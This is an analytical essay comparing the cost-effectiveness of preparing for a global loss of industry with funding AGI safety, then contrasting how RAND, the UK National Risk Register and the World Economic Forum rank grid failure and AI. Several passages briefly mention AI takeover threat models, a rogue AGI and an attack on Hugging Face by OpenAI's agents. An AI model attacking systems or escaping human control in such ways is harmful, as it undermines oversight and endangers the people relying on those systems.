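The programme would cost roughly $30 million and would not change the grid. About $5 million would pay for ten large shortwave stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 small receivers with backup power, each able to print messages through a laptop. That would put 80% of the world's people within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, or a day's travel without motor vehicles. The rest would pay for plans and for instructions on tasks such as making a stove from scrap or turning a car into an ox-drawn cart. The team wants to test the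 instructions on untrained people. Governments would also plan where city dwellers should go.

Protecting the equipment would cost far more. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening the American grid against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost $20 billion, and hardening the world's grids around $100 billion. Kappenman's $1 billion scheme covered only solar storms and only the United States. The model doesn't evaluate any of these schemes. Someone who accepts all its numbers has a reason to fund radios and farming manuals, but would still have to judge transformer protection separately.

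### The inputs

The model measures harm as a loss of "far future potential", meaning the value of everything humanity might go on to achieve. Losing 7% of it is as bad, on average, as a 7% chance of extinction. A reader on the forum asked how this percentage relates to existential risk. The question is fair because the same percentage could come from someone who is certain the future will be slightly worse or from someone who fears a small chance of losing everything.

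The model has two versions. Model 1 mostly uses Denkenberger's own estimates and a poll of people at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. Both cover a global loss of industry and a regional one that stops a tenth of the world's industry. The table gives the mean of each input, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
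| Cost of preparation | $30 million (10 to 70) | $50 million (5 to 150) |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 25 (10 to 50) | 20 (5 to 50) |
| **Global loss of industry** | | |
| Chance per year | 0.3% (0.01 to 1) | 0.09% (0.05 to 0.15) |
| Future potential lost if it happens | 16% (3 to 30) | 7% (5 to 10) |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 40% | 3% (1 to 5) |
| **Loss of a tenth of industry** | | |
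| Chance per year | 3% (0.1 to 10) | 0.4% (0.1 to 1) |
| Future potential lost if it happens | 13% (0.03 to 40) | 0.03% (0.001 to 0.1) |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 12% (3 to 30) | 5% (2 to 10) |

The text of the 2021 paper gives 0.4% where its table gives 0.03%. The 0.4% is probably a mistake, because it is four times the top of its own range and a later paper by the same team gives 0.03% for an identical range.

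For the global case, multiplying the means gives a rough version of model 2:

0.0009 × 0.07 × 0.03 × 20 years ÷ $50 million ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹³

Each dollar therefore saves a little under one trillionth of humanity's future. The full model doesn't multiply means. It draws a random value for every input from its range, works out the result, and repeats this 32,000 times. These are the published 90% ranges:

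| Spending | Trillionths of future potential gained per dollar |
|---|---|
| Preparation, model 1 (average over the programme) | 0.4 to 3,000 |
| Preparation, model 2 (average over the programme) | 0.1 to 8 |
| AGI safety, after $3 billion of spending | 0.008 to 5 |

The rough figure of 0.8 is well within model 2's range and also within the range for AGI safety. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the AGI range extends much lower, so preparation has the higher value in most of the random draws.

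### First dollars and last dollars

The results depend greatly on which dollar of preparation spending is considered. In this table, a ratio above 1 means that preparation has a higher mean benefit per dollar than AGI safety. "Confidence" is the share of draws in which preparation has the higher benefit per dollar.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1: ratio | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: ratio | Model 2: confidence |
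|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one, as of 2021 | 5,000 | Over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| The average one | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The last one of the programme | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the assumption that returns on spending are logarithmic. The team estimated that people had spent under $100,000 on this kind of preparation. With logarithmic returns, the 100,000th dollar is worth 30,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 300 times as much as the 30-millionth, whatever the chance of a blackout. In model 2, where the programme costs $50 million, the factor is 500.

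The same assumption gives the amount that could be spent on preparation in each model before AGI safety became the better choice. In model 2, the last dollar of the $50 million is worth 0.05 times as much as a dollar of AGI safety, so the two would be equal after 5% of that sum, or $2.5 million, which is enough for a small research project. In model 1, they would be equal at about $600 million, enough to fund the whole programme many times over. There is no plan for spending that much on radios and manuals, though, and returns would surely drop sooner.

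In the middle row of Model 2, preparation beats AGI safety in 76% of draws but does only a fifth as much good on average, because AGI safety does vastly more good in a few draws. If the estimates for preparation are roughly lognormal, the published ratios imply a mean for AGI safety of around 10 trillionths per dollar, twice the top of its 90% range. More than half of that mean would then come from fewer than one draw in 20.

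Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidences are probably more robust than the ratios, because a few extreme draws can't move them much. That is true, but a donor who wants to do the most expected good has to use the ratios, and in model 2 those support spending about $2.5 million on preparation but not the remaining $47.5 million.

### Where model 1 gets its optimism

The two models differ by a factor of about 100 on the yearly benefit of preparing for a global loss of industry. In Model 1, the catastrophe is about three times as likely and does about twice as much damage. The largest difference is in how much of the loss preparation would avert, which is 40% in Model 1 and 3% in the other, a factor of 13. Testing the instructions on ordinary people would cost very little and might resolve that difference, which better storm forecasts would not.

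Regional losses turn out to matter even more. Multiplying the means gives the share of humanity's future that each year of being prepared would save:

| Catastrophe | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global loss of industry | 0.3% × 16% × 40% = 0.019% | 0.09% × 7% × 3% = 0.00019% |
| Loss of a tenth of industry | 3% × 13% × 12% = 0.047% | 0.4% × 0.03% × 5% = 0.000006% |

About 70% of the benefit in model 1 therefore comes from a disaster that leaves nine-tenths of the world's industry running. This benefit depends on the claim that humanity would lose 13% of its future in such a disaster, for instance because it led to a nuclear war. Sandberg's estimate of that loss is about 400 times lower.

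The 13% comes from a survey about a different catastrophe, a 10% fall in the world's food production. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, explain that ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers and a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors. The largest part of model 1's result therefore rests on the opinions of about eight people. Denkenberger and colleagues also point out that the two catastrophes might not match, because a rich region that lost its industry would probably feed less grain to animals, which could make up for the lost harvest.

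The conference poll has a different weakness, in that its average depends heavily on how the team converted ranges into single numbers. The poll asked how much of humanity's future a global loss of industry would destroy, and people could choose only less than 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, or 10% to 100%. The team replaced each range with a value near its geometric mean, so "10% to 100%" became 30%. Half of the people chose that range, and their answers account for about 15 points of the 16% average. If they had all meant 12%, the average would have been about 7%, the same as Sandberg's.

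The poll then asked the same question, supposing that the world had spent about $30 million on preparation. Because the ranges were so wide, anyone who moved from the top range to the next one down appears to think preparation would avert 90% of the loss, and anyone who stayed in the same range appears to think it would do nothing. Many people at these conferences already put AI first, so the audience wasn't obviously friendly, but polling them right after a presentation on the subject was hardly neutral.

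### How often industry would stop

Both models give higher probabilities than the storm evidence supports. Estimates based on Roodman's work put the chance of a months-long continental blackout at 0.03% to 2% a decade, while model 1's mean for a regional loss of industry works out to about 26% a decade. Model 1 includes more causes, such as pandemics that stop trade, a conventional world war and the loss of the internet. But if the chance had been 3% a year since 1945, the world would have had only an 8% chance of avoiding such an event so far. At 1% a year, the median of the same range, that chance would have been 44%.

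For a global loss, Denkenberger and colleagues cite solar superflares that may have happened in the first millennium, at a rate of about 0.1% a year, very close to Sandberg's 0.09%. But isotopes don't show whether giant geomagnetic storms came with those events, and even a giant storm would not necessarily stop industry worldwide. If only one event in ten did so, and nothing else could, the benefit in model 2 would fall by about 90%.

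Other causes might account for some of the difference, such as several nuclear pulses at once or a pandemic so bad that power workers stay at home. The paper cites no numerical estimates for these. It also mentions that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI.

### The AI side of the comparison

The AGI half of the model began in 2017 as a project by a group in Oxford that wanted to evaluate a donation to an AI safety organisation. Denkenberger and his co-authors changed it a good deal, raising the cost of a researcher among other things, and say that their changes roughly doubled the estimated value of AGI safety. The 2022 paper, which compares AGI safety with foods that need little sunlight, describes how an updated version works:

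1. The chance that AGI destroys humanity's future in the next 100 years is about 5%, averaging two ways of estimating it.
2. About 500 people will be working on safety by the time AGI arrives. At $6 million for each career, that comes to the $3 billion margin.
3. Doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 10%.
4. The next researcher is worth about 1.4 times the average of the extra 500, because of logarithmic returns, and brings the eventual total up by 2.3 people.

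Together these give:

5% × 3% ÷ $3 billion × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²

That is about two trillionths of the future per dollar, or twice the rough figure for preparation in model 2. The AI inputs are slightly more favourable than those of 2021, so this only approximately reconstructs the argument. Over the 20 years that preparation would last, the risk of a global loss of industry reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.13%, and the AI risk is about 40 times larger. But averting 3% of the AI risk takes another $3 billion, while averting 3% of the industrial risk takes only $50 million, which is 60 times less, so the two factors nearly cancel.

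Step 3 is the weakest because nobody knows what another 500 researchers would discover. Step 4 favours AI safety because it leaves out the salaries of the extra people whom a new researcher attracts. The 100-year period also favours AI safety, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge.

### How robust the result is

To test the result, Denkenberger and colleagues moved the inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, one after another, until AGI safety came out ahead. This took seven inputs in model 1 and four in model 2. The four were the programme's cost, how long it would stay useful, the yearly chance of a global loss, and the share of the damage it would avert. (The published table lists the cost as $5 million, the low end of its range, which looks like a misprint.) The researchers conclude that it is "quite robust" that people should invest a significant amount in preparation now.

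This conclusion seems too strong. The team tested only the next dollar, which starts with an advantage of 300 to 500 times over the last dollar. For the average dollar in model 2, AGI safety already has the higher mean without any pessimistic assumptions. The team also left the AI inputs unchanged, even though one of them has a hundredfold range.

The chance that all four inputs are that bad would be about 1 in 160,000 if they were independent. It could be higher, because one person estimated all four, and someone who is too hopeful about one may be too hopeful about the others. Model 2's 20-fold advantage disappears if each input is too favourable by a factor of only a little over two.

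An early draft said "with 99%-100% confidence" that preparation was the better use of money. A forum reader called that level of confidence crazy, given that the authors also admitted the model might be wrong, and asked them to describe it as the model's result. They agreed, and the published abstract says that uncertainty about the model and the theory would probably lower the confidences, but doesn't say by how much. If there were a 20% chance that the model is worthless, and preparation had a 50% chance of being the better use of money in that case, 99% would become about 89%.

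Denkenberger and Tieman work for ALLFED, which would be an obvious candidate to run the programme, and ALLFED summarises the paper as highlighting the need for urgent work. However, two of the four authors have also published on AGI safety, and Sandberg, who had no ALLFED affiliation, supplied model 2, which is much less favourable. Including that model suggests that the paper was not meant only as an advertisement.

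The team also says that both causes save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than global poverty work does. For AGI safety, they calculated a cost of $16 to $12,000 per life. For loss of industry, they inferred the result from their long-term estimates, and they say elsewhere that it needs more work. The inference is weak because a programme can have a large effect on the distant future yet save few people in the first year.

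The model also has no separate input for the delay to AGI from a long loss of industry. That delay could make the loss seem less bad to anyone who thinks AGI will probably end badly. The benefit may be small, since a society farming by hand could hardly fund AI safety research.

### Spending and forecasts since 2021

Money for AI safety has grown. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that governments and companies are jointly funding a British alignment project. This growth doesn't necessarily change the comparison, because the model is already based on a total of $3 billion by the time AGI arrives. The next dollar for AI safety is worth half as much as in the model if the total reaches $6 billion, and three times as much if AGI comes early and the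 total reaches only $1 billion.

The comparison is much more sensitive to small amounts already spent on preparation. If that total is now $1 million instead of $100,000, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much. It is also unclear which spending to count. Denkenberger and colleagues mention past spending on organic farming and on blueprints for machines that anyone can build, and say that tens of millions of dollars of it might have been needed for preparation anyway. They count this money only when they discuss the programme's later dollars. Counting even $2.5 million of it from the start would remove preparation's advantage in model 2.

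Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AGI would cut short the benefits of preparing for grid loss, because it would either destroy humanity or provide far better technology for surviving disasters. If AGI arrived in five years, preparation would be worth a fifth as much in model 1 and a quarter as much in model 2. The forum debate *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* distinguishes this argument from the claim that AI work is more cost-effective, since either could be true without the other. A large solar storm could arrive next year, well before any AGI.

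The next table applies these changes to the ratios for the next dollar.

| Change | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5,000 | 20 |
| AGI safety gets $6 billion in total | 10,000 | 40 |
| AGI safety gets $1 billion in total | 1,700 | 7 |
| AGI arrives in five years | 1,000 | 5 |
| Preparation has already had $1 million | 500 | 2 |
| The last three together | 33 | 0.2 |

The ratios also depend on the estimate of AI risk. Using Ord's 10% in place of 5% would halve them. Using 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, would make them about 13 times larger, though extinction is a narrower outcome than the one in the model.

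The team's later work mostly extends the method to other disasters. The 2022 paper finds, with roughly 85% to 95% confidence, that foods for a world with little sunlight are more cost-effective than AGI safety, even for the last dollar of about $100 million. It uses much the same AI calculation and some of the same survey, so it isn't an independent check on the 2021 result. It adds a more cautious statement about the method, saying that the difficulty of predicting humanity's long-run future "significantly reduces our overall confidence".

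## Published rankings and why they disagree

Donors can use Denkenberger and colleagues' model to decide what to fund next. Most published rankings serve other purposes, such as planning for emergencies or finding out what worries people. AI comes first in some and thirtieth in another. Grid failure is listed among the gravest risks to a country in some rankings and is missing from others.

### A list that Congress chose

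RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress asked for the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed it to plan for catastrophes over the next 30 years.

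Congress picked those six, and RAND's researchers never assessed grid failure, so its absence doesn't mean that they thought it a smaller risk. Solar storms appear only in an example of how to reduce a risk, where the options range from stockpiling transformers and food to giving up electricity. The AI chapter also lists power grids among the systems that AI could destabilise.

Grid failure might have ranked fairly high if Congress had listed it, because Willis and colleagues define catastrophe broadly. They consider deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability, which includes people's health and control over their surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people could count as catastrophic if it brought civil society to a halt. A year without electricity across North America could do that, but it would also need global effects to meet the Act's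 definition.

Willis and colleagues place examples of the six hazards on a chart with two scales, geographic extent (from regional to global) and quality of evidence (from low to high). Neither scale has numbers, and the chart doesn't show likelihood or deaths, so it doesn't rank the hazards by danger. It is meant to help officials choose a type of response. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is good enough and doing more research where it is poor.

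The chart splits some hazards into several entries, including three for asteroids of different sizes. A 30-metre asteroid could devastate a city and arrives about once a century, while a 3-kilometre one could devastate the world and arrives about once in 10 million years. AI has one entry for AGI whose goals diverge from people's and another for its effects on existing risks. Grid failure would need similar treatment, since the term covers both a blackout that ends the next day and one that lasts a year.

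### How much evidence a ranking needs

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, the evidence is too thin for many of these risks, because some are new, some have only rare and ancient precedents, and some come from processes that scientists understand poorly. They think structured surveys of experts probably wouldn't fix this when the experts don't understand the risk well. Second, they think the six hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. They instead ask about each hazard how it could happen, what it would do, how people could reduce it and how good the evidence is.

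They report that a supervolcanic eruption of the largest kind has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of happening each year, or 0.2% over 30 years. Estimates for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, too wide to be much use in a ranking. Supervolcanoes and asteroids and comets are the only hazards for which they found the evidence good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely. For the other four hazards, including AI, they think a reliable assessment is impossible.

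They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, which they call "deeply uncertain". They cite surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 2% or 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, but treat the answers as evidence of researchers' opinions rather than a measurement of the risk. Their main conclusion is that AI would amplify other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

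Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is different from low probability. Yet they write that there is "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, which a hurried official could easily read as reassurance. Their support for the claim is weak. They cite one work on AI consciousness and another on whether the sudden new abilities of language models are a mirage. An AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to seize control, and doubts about how abilities appeared in past models are poor evidence about models in 2054.

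Homeland Security published the assessment in late October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). Willis and colleagues could then reasonably describe AI takeover scenarios as thought exercises, but the Hugging Face attack has since made the early steps of those scenarios less hypothetical.

The mitigation table also treats AI differently. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from each of the other five hazards, but for AI they consider recovery "not applicable" because nobody can specify what people would be recovering from. Nobody can prevent a solar storm, but officials can prepare for the grid failure it might cause by storing transformers, fuel and food. An emergency planner can therefore do far more about a blackout than about an AI takeover, even if the takeover is the larger risk.

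### Scoring the next few years

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. Emergency planners, businesses and charities use the register to prepare. It covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. The government asks panels of experts from industry, universities, charities and local services to challenge the scores.

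According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each risk gets a likelihood score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Two risks with the same score can therefore have different yearly rates. A 5% chance works out to about 2.5% a year for an attack but about 1% a year for an accident or natural hazard.

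Impact also runs from 1 to 5, and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for practical planning, such as deciding how many generators to buy, but it excludes most of the scenarios that existential risk researchers study, because human extinction is a highly unlikely extreme for nearly every hazard.

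The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* gives a national power outage the highest impact score, "catastrophic", and a low likelihood. The Record reported the chance as 1% to 5%. Restoring power could take up to seven days, according to Professional Security. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, according to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, so officials also look abroad. The 2026 edition includes lessons from the Iberian blackout.

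Severe space weather is a separate entry. According to the National Audit Office, the government in 2025 put its chance at 5% to 25% within five years and judged that it could cause only localised power cuts in Britain. That assessment is much closer to Roodman's view of solar storms than to Kappenman's.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, because it expects these problems to wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It assesses chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, so AI has no position on the register's grid of likelihood and impact. The grid therefore doesn't show whether the government considers AI more or less serious than a power outage.

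AI does influence the scores indirectly. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks could make it worse, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Treating AI as a risk factor suits its effects on cybercrime and a gradual loss of human influence, but it is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face took days rather than decades, so it looks more like the register's acute risks. The government published the register the day after Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents, too soon to take the attack into account.

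A risk's absence from the public register is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out. For instance, the register lists a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies, but officials presumably also worry about one that does.

### What leaders worry about

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is based mainly on a survey of 1,302 people in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. About 38% worked in business and 37% lived in Europe. In August and September 2025, respondents rated the likely impact of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Forum ranked the risks by average score. The ranking therefore measures respondents' concern, which nobody checked against evidence about the hazards.

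| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | 22 | 23 |

AI rises further between the two lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents think AI's harms are still fairly distant, or count them under other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Infrastructure's rank barely changes. Peter Giger, an executive at the insurer Zurich, thought it odd that infrastructure came "just 23rd" despite growing threats from weather, cyberattacks and conflict, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Leaders Brace for Turbulent Decade as Competition Eclipses Cooperation*.

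The categories may explain part of this. "Critical infrastructure" includes the internet, satellites, banks and water as well as electricity. Geomagnetic storms are in a separate category with earthquakes, volcanoes and asteroids, and that category ranks last of the 33 over ten years. Someone who feared a cyberattack on the grid might have expressed that fear under cyber insecurity. Many respondents could therefore worry about a year-long blackout without that worry showing up in any one category.

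The AI category is just as broad, covering any negative consequence for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. One respondent could give it a 7 because of unemployment and another because of extinction. Its fifth place is therefore a sign that leaders expect AI to do a lot of harm, but it doesn't show how they would rank AI takeover.

Averages also give a low rank to risks that most people consider minor and a few consider disastrous. If 90 out of 100 people rate a long blackout 3 and the other ten rate it 7, the average is 3.4, which would rank it below a risk that everyone rated 4. The ten might be the only ones who had studied power transformers, but their ratings count no more than anyone else's.

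In a second survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders which five risks most threatened their own countries over the next two years. Disruption to critical infrastructure came third in Australia, fourth in Algeria and fifth in Denmark. Infrastructure failure may look more serious to people thinking about one country than to people thinking about the world. The Forum's editors also gave infrastructure its own chapter, in which they warn that much of it in rich countries is 50 to 70 years old.

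### Screens, colours and priority lists

In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council searched a much longer list, of 302 hazards, for those that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and kept several, including infrastructure disruption. This is evidence that grid failure can get onto a list when its compilers start from a wide range of hazards. But a hazard passes this kind of screen if it could escalate, even if it is unlikely to.

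In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a colour scale for catastrophic risks, modelled on the one astronomers use for asteroids. They assigned the colours using their own judgement, based on each risk's probability over the next century, adjusted for severity and other factors. They rated AI red; full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; and asteroids green. They give grid failure no colour in their summary, but they rate a large global shortfall in food production orange, and a long loss of industry could cause one.

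Denkenberger helped give AI the most serious colour of any of these hazards. Three years later, he argued that the next dollar should go to preparing for grid loss. These positions are consistent because the colours don't measure what extra money would achieve.

The "four new horsemen" study of 2020, by Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher, is one of the few that compare AI directly with solar storms, the main natural threat to grids. It ranked AI above solar storms, pandemics and supervolcanoes. But ranking first among four hazards means less than ranking first on a longer list, and a solar storm is only one of the ways a grid could fail.

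Funders and career advisers rank problems to decide what to fund or recommend. 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers, judges problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability, and puts AI first. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends most of its money for catastrophic risks on AI and pandemics. Neither has grid failure among its main priorities, although Open Philanthropy knew of the risk from geomagnetic storms, which it investigated in 2014 and 2015.

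### The assessments compared

| Assessment | Purpose and method | Where grid failure lands | Where AI lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, for the US government | Helps officials plan for six hazards over 30 years, using published research | Not assessed, since Congress didn't list it | Deeply uncertain, with little evidence |
| UK government | Helps planners prepare for 95 risks over two or five years, using scores that experts review | Catastrophic impact, low likelihood | A chronic risk, assessed separately |
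| World Economic Forum | Measures leaders' concern about 33 risks over two and ten years | Infrastructure disruption is 22nd, then 23rd | 30th, then 5th |
| UN disaster office and International Science Council | Screens 302 hazards for the potential to escalate | Infrastructure disruption passes the screen | Not ranked |
| Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale | Communicates the danger over a century, using the researchers' judgement | No colour in the summary | Red |
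| "Four new horsemen" study | Compares four hazards | Solar storms only, below AI | First |
| 80,000 Hours | Advises people on careers | Not a top priority | First |
| Coefficient Giving | Chooses what to fund | Not a main programme | A main programme |

### Where the disagreements come from

Some of these disagreements arise because the lists cover different risks. The UK government assessed grid failure but Willis and colleagues didn't, so they don't contradict each other about it. Ord's table and the Persuasion Tournament also include no separate estimate for it.

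The threshold for a catastrophe explains why a power outage can have the top impact score in Britain and be absent from most lists of global risks. If the 2023 estimate for a national outage stayed the same for 30 years, the chance of at least one in that time would be:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6% at the low end

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% at the high end

That makes the outage 30 to 130 times as likely as the largest kind of volcanic eruption, which has a 0.2% chance over the same period. But the eruption could cool the whole planet, while the outage would be over in about a week. Even if the outage killed everyone in Britain, less than 1% of the world's population would die. The impact scale has no score above 5, so this outage and a pandemic in which half the population falls ill can both get the maximum.

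Time horizon matters most for AI. The Forum's respondents ranked it 25 places higher over ten years than over two, with the question otherwise unchanged. The UK register looks at most five years ahead, and over that period a power outage may well be more pressing. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 would object that five years is long enough for AI to become a serious risk, so a short horizon is neutral between the two risks only if AI develops slowly.

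Rankings also differ in how severe a version of each risk they consider. Infectious diseases came 27th in the Forum's two-year list, yet the UK government counts a new pandemic among its most significant risks, with a 5% to 25% chance within five years. The Forum asked about likely impact, while British officials scored a bad case. Asking about likely impact also lowers the ranking of a long blackout, because the most likely power cut is short.

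Much of the difference between RAND's cautious assessment of AI and Turchin and Denkenberger's red rating comes from their standards of evidence. Neither group had measurements of AI takeover, because there are none. Turchin and Denkenberger were willing to assign a colour based on judgement, while Willis and colleagues at RAND preferred to leave the likelihood open. A colour rating is more useful to someone who has to make a decision now, but it may give guesses more authority than they deserve.

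Most of the remaining disagreement arises because the rankings serve different purposes. Funders care how much others already spend on a risk, and emergency planners care whether they can prepare for it.

### What remains when the questions match

Suppose all these people used the same list of hazards and estimated how likely each was to kill more than 10% of humanity within 30 years, using any evidence they liked, including opinion. Britain's week-long outage would fall almost to the bottom, job losses from AI would no longer count, and the Forum's two positions for AI would become one.

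People would still disagree about the grid, but over the narrower questions of whether a storm or a series of nuclear pulses could destroy equipment on several continents, and how many people would starve before the power came back. Kappenman would presumably give a much higher number than Roodman.

Standardizing the rankings would hardly reduce the disagreement about AI. The tournament came close to testing this by giving everybody one definition of catastrophe and one deadline, and the AI specialists' median forecast was still nearly six times the superforecasters'. They disagree about what capable AI systems will do and whether people will be able to stop them, and a better-designed ranking can't settle that.

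Values would also keep people apart, since those who care mainly about future generations would want a separate estimate for permanent loss.

Willis and colleagues might refuse to rank the risks at all, which is defensible for a report meant to guide planning. But anyone who divides a budget among the risks can't refuse, because the split implies a judgement about them even if nobody writes it down.
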